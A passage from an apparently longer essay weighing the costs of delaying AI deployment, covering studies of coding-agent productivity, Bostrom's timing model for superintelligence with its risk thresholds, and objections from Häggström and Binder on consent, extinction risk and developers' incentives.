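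More code does not always mean more finished software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months, but the code remained more complex and had about 30 per cent more warnings of possible faults, and both problems slowed later work.

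When coding gets faster, the rest of the work on a product can still take as long as before. If writing code is 30 per cent of the work and an agent does it in half the time, the whole product takes only 15 per cent less time. Estimates of the benefit of a withheld coding agent should therefore count finished products, or hours saved on whole projects, rather than lines of code. Anthropic reports that customers who use auto mode complete 25 per cent more pull requests, but this figure measures neither finished products nor hours saved, and Anthropic sells the product.

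These results suggest that a developer should not assume that delaying an agent means a large loss to the public just because its engineers or customers are enthusiastic. They do not show that the loss from delay is small, because they cover one kind of work and the earliest tools tested are now well out of date.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The possible benefits of far more powerful AI are much larger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it could, waiting for safer AI also carries a risk, because some people will die before it arrives.

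Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. On these assumptions, launching increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of about 40 years.

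Risk aversion lowers this limit. It would be 93 per cent with the mild risk aversion in Bostrom's later models, where each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and 69 per cent for the developer in the invoice example with r(p) = p³. Both limits are still far above the risks that most people would call acceptable, because the assumed gain is so large.

The choice is more realistic if safety research can reduce the danger over time. In Bostrom's basic timing model, it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

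(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and s is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, s is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, people should wait about nine years. Starting from 20 per cent, they should wait eight months, and from 5 per cent they should not wait at all.

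Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. He recommends moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause for months or perhaps a few years. He would also rather a leading company use up some of its lead than a government impose a ban, which could become permanent or push the work into secret military projects. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were much shorter, but several came at the stage he favours.

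*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of taking the next step in AI development from the danger that existing systems pose every month. A pause in development stops only the first, so if safety research makes no progress during the pause, it only prolongs people's exposure to the existing danger. If research reduces that danger by about 10 per cent a month, a twelve-month pause adds only about seven months' worth of exposure at the original level, and development resumes with better protection.

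### Replies to the argument

Most delayed benefits still arrive. In the clinic example, if the agent stayed in use for five years, it would be worth $480 million more than the existing software. A three-month delay would lose 5 per cent of that, while an accident that led regulators to ban such agents for five years would lose all of it. Bostrom's argument is stronger because people who die during a delay never receive the benefit.

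However, his basic model exaggerates how many people die in a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, so that people live another 40 years on average. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. The current rate is lower because most people will die later, when they are old. At that rate, and with the same progress in safety, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19. This threshold would rise again as the people now alive grew older.

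A catastrophe that killed everyone would also be irreversible for humanity, not just for those who died. Even counting only people alive today, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as occur worldwide in 16 months. If a year's delay reduced the risk by one point, it would save more of them than would die because of it. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting far stronger. Bostrom leaves them out of this paper, but notes his earlier finding that even very long delays could be best for humanity's future if they made extinction less likely.

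In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models assume a concern with one's own well-being that differs a lot from most people's preferences. Häggström himself, for example, cares about future generations, a concern the models leave out. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though this is a guess and not a survey result. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

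The people who gain most from an early launch may also not be those with the most to lose. In Bostrom's basic model, someone with a life expectancy of five years should favour launching once the risk is below 65 per cent, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to about 11 per cent. He points out that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, such as the old, the sick and the poor, would favour an earlier launch. But most of a developer's leaders and investors are neither poor nor dying, and they could gain money and fame from being first.

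Even a decision-maker who cares only about surviving may accept more risk than is good for everyone else. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish people to accept more. Safer techniques might therefore reduce the danger less than expected, because selfish people could use them to launch earlier.

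A patient can choose whether to have risky surgery, but only the developer chooses whether to launch superintelligence. Häggström thinks a developer should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Even a majority would be hard to consult. Consent is more practical for a less powerful agent. A clinic can decide for itself whether to use a new agent for its paperwork, but if the agent could also expose patients' records, the patients have a claim to be asked too.
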